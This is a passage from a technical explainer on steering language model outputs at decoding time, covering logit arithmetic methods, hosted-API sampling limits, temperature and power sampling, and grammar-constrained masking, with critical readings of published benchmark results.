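In 2025, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, in *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, used the same arithmetic to make a large model reason at greater length. Their method, ThinkLogit, compares a small model before and after training on long worked solutions:

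z′ = z_large + α(z_trained − z_untrained)

The difference between the small models shows how training changed the preference for each token at this point in the text. If the large model were the same as the untrained small one, α = 1 would reproduce the trained small model exactly, because the shift would equal the log(Q/P) from the earlier section. For any other large model, the method assumes that training would have changed it in roughly the same way as the small one.

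The token "Wait" often begins a correction. Suppose we treat all other tokens as a single alternative, and training raised the probability of "Wait" in the small model from 0.02 to 0.20, which multiplies its odds by 12.25. ThinkLogit with α = 1 multiplies the large model's odds of "Wait" by the same factor, which raises a probability of 0.01 to 0.11.

The main experiment steered Qwen2.5-32B, which has 32 billion weights, using two models with 1.5 billion each. All three have to run at every token. The small ones add only about a tenth more weights, but the prototype ran them one after another and produced about 25% fewer tokens per second. The models also need the same vocabulary, since the method subtracts logits token by token. To steer a Llama model with a Qwen one, Zhang and colleagues paired each token with the most similarly spelled one in the other vocabulary. They also left the first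 100 tokens of each answer unsteered, because steering from the start made the text repetitive.

A log-ratio can be large even when both probabilities are negligible. If training raises a token's probability from one in a billion to one in 100,000, the log-ratio is 9.2. *Distribution-Aligned Decoding for Efficient LLM Task Adaptation* (Hu, Han and colleagues, 2025) compares a briefly fine-tuned model with the original and applies the resulting logit shift only to tokens that have at least a set fraction of the top token's probability. The printed formula has the wrong sign, so a positive strength lowers the logits of tokens that fine-tuning made more likely.

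Xia and Deng (2026), in *SDA*, avoid the second model by running the same one with and without an instruction such as a request to be helpful. If P₂ is the distribution with the instruction and P₁ the one without it, the new log-probabilities are

log P₂ + k·a·(log P₂ − log P₁)

which exaggerates the effect of the instruction. The operator sets k, and a depends on a grade out of 100 that an outside model, GPT-4.1, gives to a first draft. A perfect grade makes a zero, and a grade of 50 makes it 0.46. The method therefore requires two computations per token as well as the draft and its grade. In the experiments GPT-4.1 also judged the final answers, so the reported gains may partly reflect what that one model rates highly.

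### How well the word table works

An and colleagues tested SWAI by having Llama 3.1 8B rewrite news articles at one of the three reading levels and Wikipedia editors' requests at one of three levels of politeness. GPT-4o then judged the level of each rewrite. The methods they compared included GeDi, another method from 2021, which uses a small model to estimate how likely each possible next token is to belong to text of the desired kind.

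| Method | Reading level, accuracy | Politeness, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 37.11% | 56.70% |
| GeDi | 38.96% | 22.08% |
| DExperts | 35.06% | 68.83% |
| SWAI | 84.53% | 77.20% |

Random guessing among three levels would score about 33%, so none of the rival methods had much effect on reading level. But the rivals were weak, partly because the experiment used a version of Llama without instruction training, which puts prompting at a disadvantage. The DExperts figures are exactly what we would see if GPT-4o had assigned every text to the same level, which may point to a faulty set-up. They are also consistent with a test on only 77 texts. SWAI's 84.53% is its best result across four strengths.

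The politeness results are closer, and SWAI's text was less fluent by one measure. Its perplexity, which is higher when a language model predicts the text less well, was 25.9, compared with 15.6 for DExperts and 18.6 for prompting.

Tests with altered tables give better evidence that the steering depends on the word statistics. Shuffling the scores among the tokens, with nothing else changed, lowered reading-level accuracy by 28 to 46 percentage points, so boosting 50 arbitrary tokens is not enough. Using the advanced table for texts that were supposed to be elementary lowered accuracy from 91.7% to 9.5%, which indicates that the wrong table moves the text away from the intended level.

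Three human raters also recognised the intended level more often than chance. They were right on 78% of elementary texts, 63% of intermediate ones and 73% of advanced ones, for an average of 71%, well below GPT-4o's figure. Every rater's score is a multiple of 1/17, which suggests a small sample of 17 texts per level.

A further experiment tested control of toxicity, including whether each method could produce toxic text on request. Prompting almost never did, with a recall of 0.5%. SWAI had a recall of 38.46% and a precision of 97.56%, meaning that 97.56% of the texts judged toxic were supposed to be toxic. DExperts had a higher published F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), at 0.585 compared with 0.552 for SWAI.

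However, the two F1 scores seem to measure different things. SWAI's is the harmonic mean of its precision and recall for toxic text. The same calculation with DExperts' published precision and recall would give 0.645, but its reported F1 is 0.585, which fits an average of separate F1 scores for toxic and non-toxic text. Averaging SWAI's scores for the two classes gives 0.70, so the published figures do not show that DExperts was better.

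### Why accuracy peaks although the theorem holds

On reading level, accuracy rose from 64.67% at δ = 1.0 to 84.53% at 1.5, then fell at 2.0 and again at 2.5. Changing δ by 0.5 therefore shifted accuracy by about 20 percentage points, although An and colleagues conclude that δ does not need delicate tuning for each task.

This is consistent with the earlier theorem that the expected score never falls as the strength rises. SWAI's expected score at a step is the probability of choosing a favoured token, which rises with δ for any fixed preceding text. Accuracy instead depends on whether the finished text reads like the target level.

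The peak must come from combining steps that respond differently to δ, because no single step can produce one. The constant boost leaves the relative probabilities unchanged among the favoured tokens and among the rest. The expected quality of the next token, by any measure, is therefore a weighted average of two fixed numbers, one for each group. Raising δ shifts weight from one group to the other, so expected quality can only rise steadily, fall steadily or stay the same.

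Suppose that at some steps several words fit, and the favoured ones are simpler and have a combined starting probability of 0.4. At other steps, such as the second half of a name, only one token fits, and it is not among the 50 favoured tokens. The favoured tokens have a combined starting probability of 0.02 at these steps, and choosing any of them is an error.

| δ | Chance of a simpler word where several fit | Chance of an error where one token fits | Chance of no error in ten such places |
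|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 82% |
| 1.0 | 0.64 | 0.05 | 58% |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 42% |
| 2.0 | 0.83 | 0.13 | 25% |
| 2.5 | 0.89 | 0.20 | 11% |

The chance of a favoured token rises with δ in both situations, in line with the theorem. But as δ rises from 1.5 to 2.5, the chance of a simpler word grows by less than a fifth, while the chance of an error more than doubles. Some middle strength will be best if a text has to be both simple and coherent to count as elementary. An and colleagues explain the decline similarly, saying that a large bias favours characteristic words that fit the context less well.

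ThinkLogit also works best at a middle setting. Zhang and colleagues tried five strengths from 0.5 to 1.5, and α = 1 gave the highest accuracy. An operator has to find the best strength by testing finished texts, because it can't be calculated at a single step.

### What callers and operators can set

Users of hosted models have less and less access to these methods. OpenAI's reference page still describes a temperature between 0 and 2, the token bias, and an option that returns the log-probabilities of up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. But according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, fixes temperature and top_p and returns no log-probabilities. For GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's instruction to stop requesting log-probabilities applies only when reasoning is switched on. The changelog entry for GPT-6.2, dated 17 November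 2026, does not mention log-probabilities.

Anthropic restricted its sampling settings in stages. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, let callers set either temperature or top_p, but not both. OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* lists temperature, top_p and top_k as removed in Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic has kept this restriction for Claude Fable 5.2.

SWAI ranks 100 candidates and chooses a new set to boost at every step, so it is a poor fit even for a model that accepts a token bias and returns 20 log-probabilities. A caller would have to request one token at a time and choose among 20 candidates instead of 100. ThinkLogit works on the whole vocabulary, so it needs all the logits.

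Operators who run the model themselves can get the full set of logits. According to NVIDIA, SGLang, a program for serving language models, can run an operator's own code on the logits at every step if the operator enables this. The code receives one row of logits for each request and any settings for that request, but not the text so far. This is enough for SWAI, which needs only the logits and a table, but not for ThinkLogit, whose small models have to read the text. When NVIDIA's Dynamo runs on SGLang, the only logit processing it supports so far is a built-in test that forces the reply "Hello world!", and NVIDIA has postponed support for loading an operator's own code.

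### Meanings and abilities that a shift cannot supply

A score for each token cannot represent a meaning that depends on how words combine. "Thanks" has the highest score in SWAI's table for politeness, and it has the same score in "Thanks for your help" and "Thanks for nothing". In the toxicity table, the highest-scoring token is "you", and "her", "black", "woman" and "women" are among the top 50. These words are not toxic, but they occur often in toxic text. An operator who used the table to make text less toxic would also make the model less likely to mention women or Black people.

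A related problem is that a test of reading level would not detect when a text contradicts itself. In one published sample, an elementary text about the Amazon, the model writes that rainforest does not exist only in Africa, then adds that there are other rainforests in other parts of Africa. The words are simple, so the text can still pass as elementary. The sample does not show that steering caused the mistake, because there is no unsteered version for comparison and a model of this size also makes such mistakes without steering.

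Shifts from a second model can depend on all the preceding text, so they can change more than vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues tested ThinkLogit on four sets of competition mathematics problems and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over eight attempts at each question.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH, hardest level | GPQA Diamond | Average |
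|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model alone | 14.6 | 8.3 | 57.2 | 44.7 | 36.9 | 32.3 |
| Small trained model alone | 16.2 | 18.8 | 51.2 | 47.5 | 28.9 | 32.5 |
| Large model with ThinkLogit | 22.5 | 19.2 | 62.2 | 55.3 | 41.8 | 40.2 |
| Large model, fully trained | 45.8 | 35.0 | 76.9 | 72.7 | 55.6 | 57.2 |

On average, the combination beats each of its parts by almost 8 percentage points. Length alone doesn't explain the gain, because forcing longer answers by replacing the end-of-text token with "Wait" improved accuracy less. But on AIME 2025, the steered large model was barely better than the small one, which needs far less computing power.

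ThinkLogit closes only about a third of the gap between the untrained large model and one trained directly on long solutions. The small model can indicate where to check a step or start again, but its own reasoning ability limits how much it helps. Where neither model gives the correct next step much probability, adding their logits will rarely produce it.

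## Does control over each token give control over the whole answer?

SWAI and ThinkLogit adjust one token at a time, but people judge the finished text. The one-step theorem guarantees that a stronger tilt never lowers the expected score of the next token. It doesn't cover the total score of an answer, which can fall with every increase in the tilt, even when the answer is only two tokens long.

### A tilt that lowers the total score

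Suppose a base model starts its answer with token A or token B, each with probability 0.5, and each token has only one possible continuation. Token A scores 1 and its continuation scores 0. Token B scores 0 and its continuation scores 2. The answer that starts with A therefore totals 1, the answer that starts with B totals 2, and the base model's expected total is 1.5.

An operator who tilts each token by its own score with λ = 2 multiplies A's weight by exp(2) and leaves B's unchanged, so A's probability rises to 0.881. The second token has no alternative, so the tilt can't affect it, and the expected total falls to 1.12. If the operator instead tilts each complete answer by its total, A's weight is multiplied by exp(2) and B's by exp(4). B's probability then rises to 0.881, and the expected total rises to 1.88.

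| λ | Expected total, tilting each token | Expected total, tilting whole answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 1.27 | 1.73 |
| 2 | 1.12 | 1.88 |
| 4 | 1.02 | 1.98 |

The theorem holds in both columns, but it applies to different scores. When the operator tilts each token, it applies to the first token's expected score, which rises from 0.5 to 0.88 at λ = 2. But the second token's expected score falls from 1 to 0.24, so the expected total falls from 1.5 to 1.12. When the operator tilts whole answers, the theorem applies to the total. Control that is monotone at every step can therefore lower the expected score of the whole answer as λ rises.

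Tilting whole answers is harder because the software still has to write them one token at a time. To follow the tilted distribution, it must give each possible first token x a probability proportional to

q(x) · exp(λs(x)) · Σ_c q(c | x) exp(λs(c))

where q is the base model's probability, c runs over every possible continuation after x, and s(c) is the continuation's total score. Without the sum, this is the ordinary tilt of a single token. In the example, the sum is 1 after A and exp(4) after B, which is enough to reverse the preference. There are far too many continuations to add up, so operators usually estimate the sum with a value function. Masks applied token by token also leave out this kind of sum and distort the distribution over answers as a result.

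### Temperature and the number of endings

The same problem affects temperature. Suppose a model has a 0.6 probability of starting its answer with A and then chooses among ten equally likely endings, so each complete answer that starts with A has probability 0.06. It has a 0.4 probability of starting with B, after which only one ending is possible, so the answer that starts with B is the most probable.

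A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities at each token and rescales them to sum to 1. A's probability becomes 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 69%. Suppose we instead square the probabilities of complete answers. The ten A answers then have a weight of 0.0036 each, or 0.036 together, and the B answer has a weight of 0.16. Rescaling makes B's probability 82%.

Here, lowering the temperature reduces the answer's average log-probability under the base model from −2.05 to −2.23, even though it should favour more probable text. Squaring the probabilities of whole answers instead raises the average to −1.26.

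The two results differ because temperature rescales at every token. After A, it squares ten probabilities of 0.1 and scales them back up to 0.1 each, so splitting A's probability among ten endings doesn't lower its total. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that the two methods agree only if the product of all the rescaling sums is the same for every complete answer. Here the product is 0.52 × 0.1 for answers that start with A and 0.52 × 1 for the one that starts with B.

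*Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact correction for any exponent α. It multiplies each token's temperature-adjusted weight by the sum of the probabilities of all continuations after that token, each raised to the power α. The last token has no continuations, so ordinary temperature needs no correction there.

Which distribution is better depends on the task. If A's ten endings are ten wordings of the same correct answer, squaring whole-answer probabilities makes the model less likely to give that answer.

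### When ordinary temperature is close to optimal

Papagiannis, Grama and Szpankowski (2026), in *The Optimal Decoder is Tilted Temperature*, treat the choice of sampling rule as an optimisation problem. A model writes k answers and succeeds if at least one passes a test, for example if a program runs correctly. They maximise the chance of success, known as pass@k, under two limits. The average entropy per token must stay above a floor, which keeps the answers varied, and the average of −log p per token must stay below a ceiling, which keeps them plausible to the base model. When both limits bind, the best distribution over complete answers is

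q*(answer) ∝ (p(answer) · exp(ηU))^(1/T)

where U is 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails, T acts as a temperature and η sets how strongly the rule favours passing answers. The optimum thus combines a power of the base probability with an exponential tilt, both applied to whole answers.

For fixed limits, the same distribution is best for every number of samples k. The optimisation therefore doesn't by itself justify the common practice of raising the temperature when drawing more samples. The optimal temperature rises with k only if an additional rule raises the entropy floor as k grows.

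The operator doesn't know U while the model is writing. Papagiannis and colleagues show that ordinary temperature comes close to the optimum without knowing U under two conditions, one of which is that U increases roughly linearly with the answer's average log-probability per token. The tilt towards passing answers then becomes part of the power, and the entropy floor sets the exponent.

This condition is very hard for a pass/fail test to meet. If ε is the largest deviation from the line, the resulting power distribution's success rate is provably at most 2ε below the optimum. But if one passing and one failing answer have the same average log-probability, any line is off by at least 0.5 for one of them. Then 2ε is at least 1, so the bound doesn't exclude any possible success rate.

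The other condition is that the correction for the rest of the answer, which Papagiannis and colleagues call Ψ, is about the same for every candidate next token. In the last example, Ψ is the sum over continuations, which is 0.1 after A and 1 after B. If log Ψ differs by at most δ between candidates, their upper limit on the total variation distance at that step is (exp(δ) − 1)/2. In the example, δ is log 10, so the limit is 4.5, which is uninformative because the distance can never exceed 1. The earlier tanh formula gives a much tighter limit. A spread of δ is equivalent to an error of at most δ/2 on each logit, so the limit is tanh(δ/4), or 0.52, and the actual distance is 0.51.

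The experiments tested two methods on three models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights, using two sets of short programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. One method, CTD, sets an ordinary temperature from the entropy floor. The other, TMAD-Gated, looks a few tokens ahead at uncertain points and adds an estimate of the chance of success to the log-probabilities. TMAD-Gated had the highest pass@k in 16 of 18 comparisons, and CTD roughly matched a temperature chosen by trial.

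| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, pass@5 | Tuned temperature | CTD | TMAD-Gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 46.2% | 45.1% | 47.6% |
| MBPP | 36.7% | 38.2% | 54.5% |

Each test set had only 64 problems, and the HumanEval differences are smaller than the standard deviation between runs, about 5 points. The gain on MBPP is much too large to be noise. But TMAD-Gated's estimates come from a predictor trained on rollouts from other problems in the same collection, so the gain reflects both extra information about which continuations succeed and better use of the base model's probabilities.

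### Are more probable answers more often right?

Sharpening a model's distribution helps only if its more probable answers are also better. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, tested this on Qwen and Olmo models using eight ways of choosing text and six benchmarks, which covered mathematics, code, science, medicine, general knowledge and following instructions.

Across different questions, answers with higher log-probability are usually more likely to be correct. When Qwen3-8B-Base's answers to MATH500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, were sorted into ten groups by log-probability, a group's average log-probability correlated almost perfectly with its accuracy. The correlation was weaker but positive on four other benchmarks and negative on a test of following instructions. Averaging within groups hides most of the variation between individual answers,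 so these correlations overstate how well probability identifies a correct answer.

The relationship was stronger where models were more accurate. Across all combinations of model, benchmark and method, the correlation between accuracy and the strength of the relationship was 0.66 for base models and 0.59 for models with further training.

Changing a method's settings almost always made the text more probable, but accuracy fell about as often as it rose. No method reliably beat ordinary sampling at temperature 0.25 across models and benchmarks.

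Zenn and Geiping also compared 32 answers to the same question, all drawn at temperature 0.25. The correlations between probability and correctness were spread evenly around zero, and only MATH500 had a positive average.

These results are compatible because questions differ in difficulty. Suppose a model's answers to an easy question all have log-probabilities near −10 and are right 90% of the time, while its answers to a hard question all have log-probabilities near −50 and are right 10% of the time. Probability then predicts correctness well across the two questions, even if it doesn't help choose among the answers to either one.

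For an operator who raises whole-answer probabilities to a power α, only the comparison within a question matters. Raising α is an exponential tilt with log p as the score, so the earlier covariance formula applies:

d(accuracy)/dα = Cov(correctness, log p)

The covariance is over possible answers to one question, under the distribution at that α. If the wrong answers tend to be more probable, sharpening lowers accuracy on that question. The 32 answers in the experiment were sampled at a low temperature, which had already sharpened the distribution, so a near-zero correlation among them doesn't mean that the first increases in α are useless.

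### Sampling from a power of the base model

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed drawing complete answers from p^α, which they call the power distribution, as a substitute for further training. They avoid the sum over all answers with a standard procedure called Metropolis–Hastings. The software writes a draft, picks a random position in it and rewrites everything after that point. It then accepts the new version with probability

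min(1, [p(new)^α · g(old | new)] / [p(old)^α · g(new | old)])

where g is the probability of proposing one version from the other. The sum over all answers would appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. With enough repetitions the drafts follow the power distribution, but the number needed can grow exponentially with length. Karan and Du used α = 4, built up answers in blocks of 192 tokens and made ten rewriting attempts per block.

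They compared the results with reinforcement learning, here a form of training on mathematics problems that rewards correct final answers.

| Model and benchmark | No adjustment | Temperature 0.25 | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
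| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA Diamond | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, GPQA Diamond | 27.3% | 29.3% | 36.4% | 35.9% |

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, power sampling recovers 87% of the improvement from reinforcement learning. But ordinary low-temperature sampling recovers 67% with no extra computation. Sampling at temperature 1 is a weak baseline for mathematics, because one unlikely token can spoil a solution.

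The largest reported gains, on HumanEval, are harder to interpret because papers disagree on the unadjusted model's score. Karan and Du report that power sampling raises Phi-3.5-mini's score from 21.3% to 73.2%, but Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Power-SMC*, measured 51.8% for the same unadjusted model. Much of the apparent gain may therefore depend on details of the test, such as how the software extracts code from an answer.

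Power sampling also needs much more computation than ordinary sampling. Karan and Du estimate that it generates 8.84 times as many tokens on MATH500. The rewriting attempts have to run one after another, and Azizi and colleagues found that the procedure took 28.3 times as long on Qwen2.5-7B.

Several 2026 papers try to reduce the computation or make better use of the attempts. One with the same main title, *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), keeps the procedure but starts its rewrites where the next token is most uncertain. Azizi and colleagues write many answers in parallel at temperature 1/α, give each a weight that corrects for the missing sum, and periodically replace low-weight answers with copies of high-weight ones. Their method scored 71.5% on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 70.6% for the original procedure, and took 1.61 times as long as ordinary sampling. The running time understates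 the total computation because a graphics processor computes all the parallel answers at once.

Ji and colleagues instead estimate the sum directly by generating eight trial continuations for each of eight candidates. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, they cut the time per problem from 2.5 minutes to 0.22 minutes and scored 75.8%, a point more than the original. On Qwen2.5-32B, their method scored 74.8%, compared with 57.7% without adjustment and 68.2% at temperature 0.25.

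### Do the samplers reach their target?

None of these procedures seems to reach the power distribution in practice. In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) found that at high α the rewriting procedure rarely accepts a draft unless it is more probable than the current one, and then gets stuck. When they ran the parallel method with 64 answers, the final set had only six distinct beginnings.

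They then tried a much simpler search, which writes 16 answers in parallel and, every 64 tokens, keeps only copies of the four most probable. On MATH500 with the Qwen2.5-7B base model, it scored 70.0%, compared with 70.6% for the method of Azizi and colleagues and 63.1% for temperature 0.25. Most of the benefit seems to come from searching for probable text, whether or not the answers follow p^α.

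To test the target itself, Talwar and colleagues fine-tuned models to match the power distribution at α = 4. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it isn't control at the outputs, but it comes much closer to the target than the samplers do. It raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's MATH500 score from 75.4% at temperature 0.25 to 78.4%, and its GPQA Diamond score from 35.1% to 41.0%. The fine-tuned Phi-3.5-mini scored 43.6% on MATH500, below the parallel sampler's 46.6%. The Qwen2.5-7B base model collapsed into answers that were much too short.

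Short answers have an advantage because every additional token multiplies the answer's probability by a number no greater than 1. If each token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of 10 tokens is about 13,000 times as probable as one of 100 tokens. Raising both probabilities to the fourth power increases the ratio to about 3 × 10¹⁶. The samplers avoid collapsing to short answers because they never get close enough to their target distribution.

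The exponent is also an uneven control. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, show that for α slightly above 1, the KL divergence from the base model is about

(α − 1)²/2 · Var(log p)

where the variance is over answers to one question. At α = 1.1, the divergence is 0.005 if the standard deviation of log p is 1, and 0.5 if it is 10. Whole answers can differ by tens or hundreds in log-probability, so the earlier smoothness limit of (range)²/4 is far too large to be useful. Raising α steadily increases the expected log-probability, but a setting that barely affects one question may leave another with almost a single possible answer.

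### How much redistribution can do

Sharpening can also interfere with self-consistency, a common method that draws several answers from a model and takes a majority vote on the final result. Suppose a model reaches the right result by three different routes, each with probability 0.2, and a wrong result by one route with probability 0.3. The right result wins the vote by 0.6 to 0.3. Raising each route's probability to the fourth power changes the total weights to 0.0048 for the right result and 0.0081 for the wrong one, so the wrong result wins.

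Yang and colleagues tested this by drawing eight answers per question from three models on three benchmarks and weighting the answers as power sampling with α = 4 would. The weighted vote scored lower than an equal vote in seven of the nine combinations of model and benchmark. In the worst case, on a set of competition mathematics problems, the score fell from 34.1% to 15.7%, below the 21.5% for a single unweighted answer. This may be partly because the weights favor short answers. When they based the weights on each answer's rank and capped the advantage of the most probable answers, the large losses disappeared, but the largest gain over an equal vote was only 1.5 points.

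An equal vote can do better than power sampling. In tests by Ji and colleagues with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vote among 16 answers scored 78.9% on MATH500, higher than both their power sampler and the version of the model trained with reinforcement learning. With the same model, their sampler did better than the vote on code and science questions.

Redistribution helps less once training has already sharpened a model. On DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL, which had been trained with reinforcement learning, Ji and colleagues raised the MATH500 score only from 49.2% to 50.2%, and temperature 0.25 lowered it to 41.2%.

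In Karan and Du's experiments, power sampling solved more of MATH500 than the base model did with a few attempts per problem, but the base model caught up with many attempts. This suggests that power sampling mostly found sooner what the base model would eventually have written. If a model solves a problem once in 20 attempts, some redistribution of probability among its outputs would make it succeed every time, but the model's own probabilities can guide an operator to that redistribution only if the correct attempt is more probable than the other 19.

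## Can unwanted outputs be ruled out?

Sharpening a model's output distribution makes some outputs less likely but never impossible. Masking is the only operation on the logits that guarantees a token will never appear, whatever the prompt or the length of the text.

The guarantee covers tokens, but operators usually care about content. If a children's story service masks the token "killed", the model can still spell the word with smaller tokens such as "kill" and "ed", or write that the wolf ate the grandmother. Software that tracks the text so far can block every spelling of a word by masking whichever token would complete it, but it can't list every way of describing a death.

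### Enforcing a format

Masks are much better suited to enforcing formats, because a program can check a format exactly. An operator may need every answer in JSON, a standard text format for data, or in SQL, a language for querying databases. The operator writes the format as a grammar, a set of rules that defines which strings are valid. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes how a parser reads the unfinished text at each step and returns the tokens that the grammar allows next. The software masks all other tokens, then samples from the allowed ones or picks the most likely one as usual.

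*Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) reports that grammar-constrained decoding runs at close to the speed of unconstrained generation, after some preprocessing for each combination of grammar and vocabulary.

When a mask enforces a grammar, every finished answer is valid, but the model may not finish. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) mentions models that keep opening brackets under a mask and never close them all. A valid answer can also be wrong, because a grammar can require a number in the field for a person's age but can't ensure that it is the right number.

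### Why masking distorts the valid answers

Masking also changes how often the model gives each valid answer. The natural target is the model's own distribution with the invalid answers removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled to sum to 1. Masking token by token does not generally produce this distribution.

Suppose a model starts its answer with A (probability 0.9) or B (probability 0.1), and each letter can be followed by one permitted ending or one forbidden ending. The permitted ending has probability 0.1 after A and 0.9 after B. Without a mask, the permitted A answer has probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the permitted B answer has probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the correct split among permitted answers is 50/50. A mask changes nothing at the first step, because both letters can still lead to a permitted ending. It then forces that ending at the second step, so 90% of the answers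 are A and 10% are B.

To get the correct split, the software must give each allowed token x a probability proportional to

q(x) · Φ(x)

where q is the base model's probability and Φ(x) is the chance that the model, continuing freely after x, will end with a valid answer. This is the value function from earlier, with a final score of 1 for valid answers and 0 for the rest, so the missing correction is a shift of log Φ(x). Masking treats Φ as 1 for every allowed token. Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, prove that masking is exact at a step only if Φ is the same for all allowed tokens.

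The primary work on this distortion is *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024). They asked the language model Mixtral for a binary string ending in 1, which it produced about 90% of the time. They then imposed a grammar that accepts only 00000 and any five-digit string starting with 1. The masked model chose 0 as its first digit about half the time and was then forced to write 00000, so only 30% of its strings ended in 1. If every digit were equally likely, the correct probability of 00000 would be 1/17, since the grammar accepts 17 strings, but masking would raise it to 1/2.

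The distortion can be large in practical formats too. For small sets of 3 to 24 valid JSON strings, Nie and colleagues found total variation distances of 0.17 to 0.68 between the masked and correct distributions of Qwen3-8B. For balanced brackets nested up to three deep, the distance was 0.996. The unmasked model almost never writes such strings (Φ is about 10⁻⁷ at the start), so small differences in how it would continue determine the correct proportions.

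### Correcting the proportions, and what it costs

Calculating Φ exactly is #P-hard for general grammars, as Nie and colleagues prove. It is at least as hard as a large family of counting problems for which nobody knows an efficient method. They also give a limit on the damage from an approximation. If every estimate of Φ is within δ of the truth, and Φ averages Φ̄ over the tokens the masked model would choose, the total variation distance at that step is at most

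δ/(Φ̄ − δ)

In the example with A and B, Φ̄ is 0.18. An error of 0.05 gives a limit of 0.385, barely below the distance of 0.40 that plain masking produces. But the worst error of size 0.05 causes a distance of only 0.18. For the bracket strings, the formula gives no guarantee unless the error is below about 10⁻⁷.

Rejection sampling avoids the calculation by letting the model write freely, discarding invalid answers and keeping the first valid one, which follows the correct distribution exactly. In the example, this takes 5.6 attempts on average. But when Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, prompted Llama-3.1-8B to write test files for a database program, only 2 of 500 attempts were valid.

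Park and colleagues proposed ASAp, which samples under the mask and records how much probability the model gave to invalid continuations along each answer. It uses this record to correct later answers. The first answer in the example would still follow the 90/10 split, but once ASAp has seen both letters, the split is 50/50. Real grammars take far longer, and in some of Park and colleagues' tests the results had barely improved after 2,000 samples. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that ASAp must discover each error separately, and the number of possible errors can grow exponentially with length.

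The method of Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues starts with an answer generated under the mask, cuts it at a random point and rewrites the rest under the mask. It then accepts or rejects the new version by the Metropolis–Hastings rule that power sampling uses. Every draft is valid, and more rewrites bring the distribution closer to the correct one, but there is no clear point to stop.

CARS, the method of Parys and colleagues, is a form of rejection sampling that uses each draw to improve later ones. After a draw, it checks every position in the text, lists all the tokens that would have been invalid there, and removes their probability from later draws. In the example, one draw that starts with A reveals the forbidden ending after A, which has a total probability of 0.81. Removing it raises the chance that the next draw is valid from 18% to 95%. Valid answers keep their correct proportions throughout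 because the method removes only invalid ones.

Parys and colleagues compared these approaches by having Llama-3.1-8B turn 1,034 questions into database queries. They counted a query as correct if it returned the right result.

| Method | Correct queries | Answers generated per question |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 52.5% | 1.00 |
| Rejection sampling | 57.6% | 2.06 |
| CARS | 57.8% | 1.11 |
| Rewriting under the mask, 10 steps | 56.9% | 10.00 |

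Removing the distortion gained about 5 percentage points, several times the standard deviation between runs. Rejection sampling and CARS sample from the same distribution, so the 0.2-point difference between them is noise. The model already writes valid queries about half the time, so even plain rejection sampling is practical here.

CARS works less well when an error shows up late in the output. If a particular token must appear at position 20, each failed attempt rules out only one of a huge number of 19-token beginnings. In another test on database scripts, no exact method obtained 100 valid answers from the Qwen models in 2,000 attempts.

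The correct proportions are the model's own, so they are also only as good as the model. In one programming task that Park and colleagues sampled 2,000 times, ASAp gave a correct program 1,588 times and masking 12 times. In another, ASAp succeeded 69 times and masking 363 times. Masking can favour the right answer by luck, and an operator who needs one working program has no reason to prefer the model's proportions. The proportions matter more to someone who wants varied outputs, for example to test software with many inputs.

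A correction that takes less computation estimates Φ in advance. In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) draw 1,000 unconstrained answers for a grammar and record whether each is valid. They then fit a small model that predicts validity from the parser's current state and the candidate token. During generation, the software adds the logarithm of this prediction to each allowed token's logit.

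On 14 grammars for short logical expressions, the average KL divergence from the correct distribution was 0.165 for masking and 0.038 for the simplest version with full access to the parser's state. That version was also slightly faster, taking 2.5 seconds per answer compared with 3.0 for masking, probably because it avoided long detours. ASAp took 16.6 seconds and had a higher divergence than masking, but Özgü and colleagues stopped it after 100 samples, well before it could converge. Masking was still closest to the correct distribution on one of four database queries.

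The method needs a model that gets the format right fairly often without help. If only 0.4% of answers were valid, as with the database test files, 1,000 answers would contain about four valid examples to learn from.

An error in this prediction changes only how often each valid output appears, because the mask still blocks every invalid token. An operator who wants to exclude a meaning has no parser to enforce the exclusion, so what gets through depends on the prediction.

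### Using a value function to avoid unsafe answers

Suppose a judge can label any finished answer as safe or unsafe. The value function V is the probability that the base model will end with a safe answer. Controlled decoding, a method from 2023, adds λV to each candidate token's logit. This exponential tilt makes low-value tokens less likely but never impossible.

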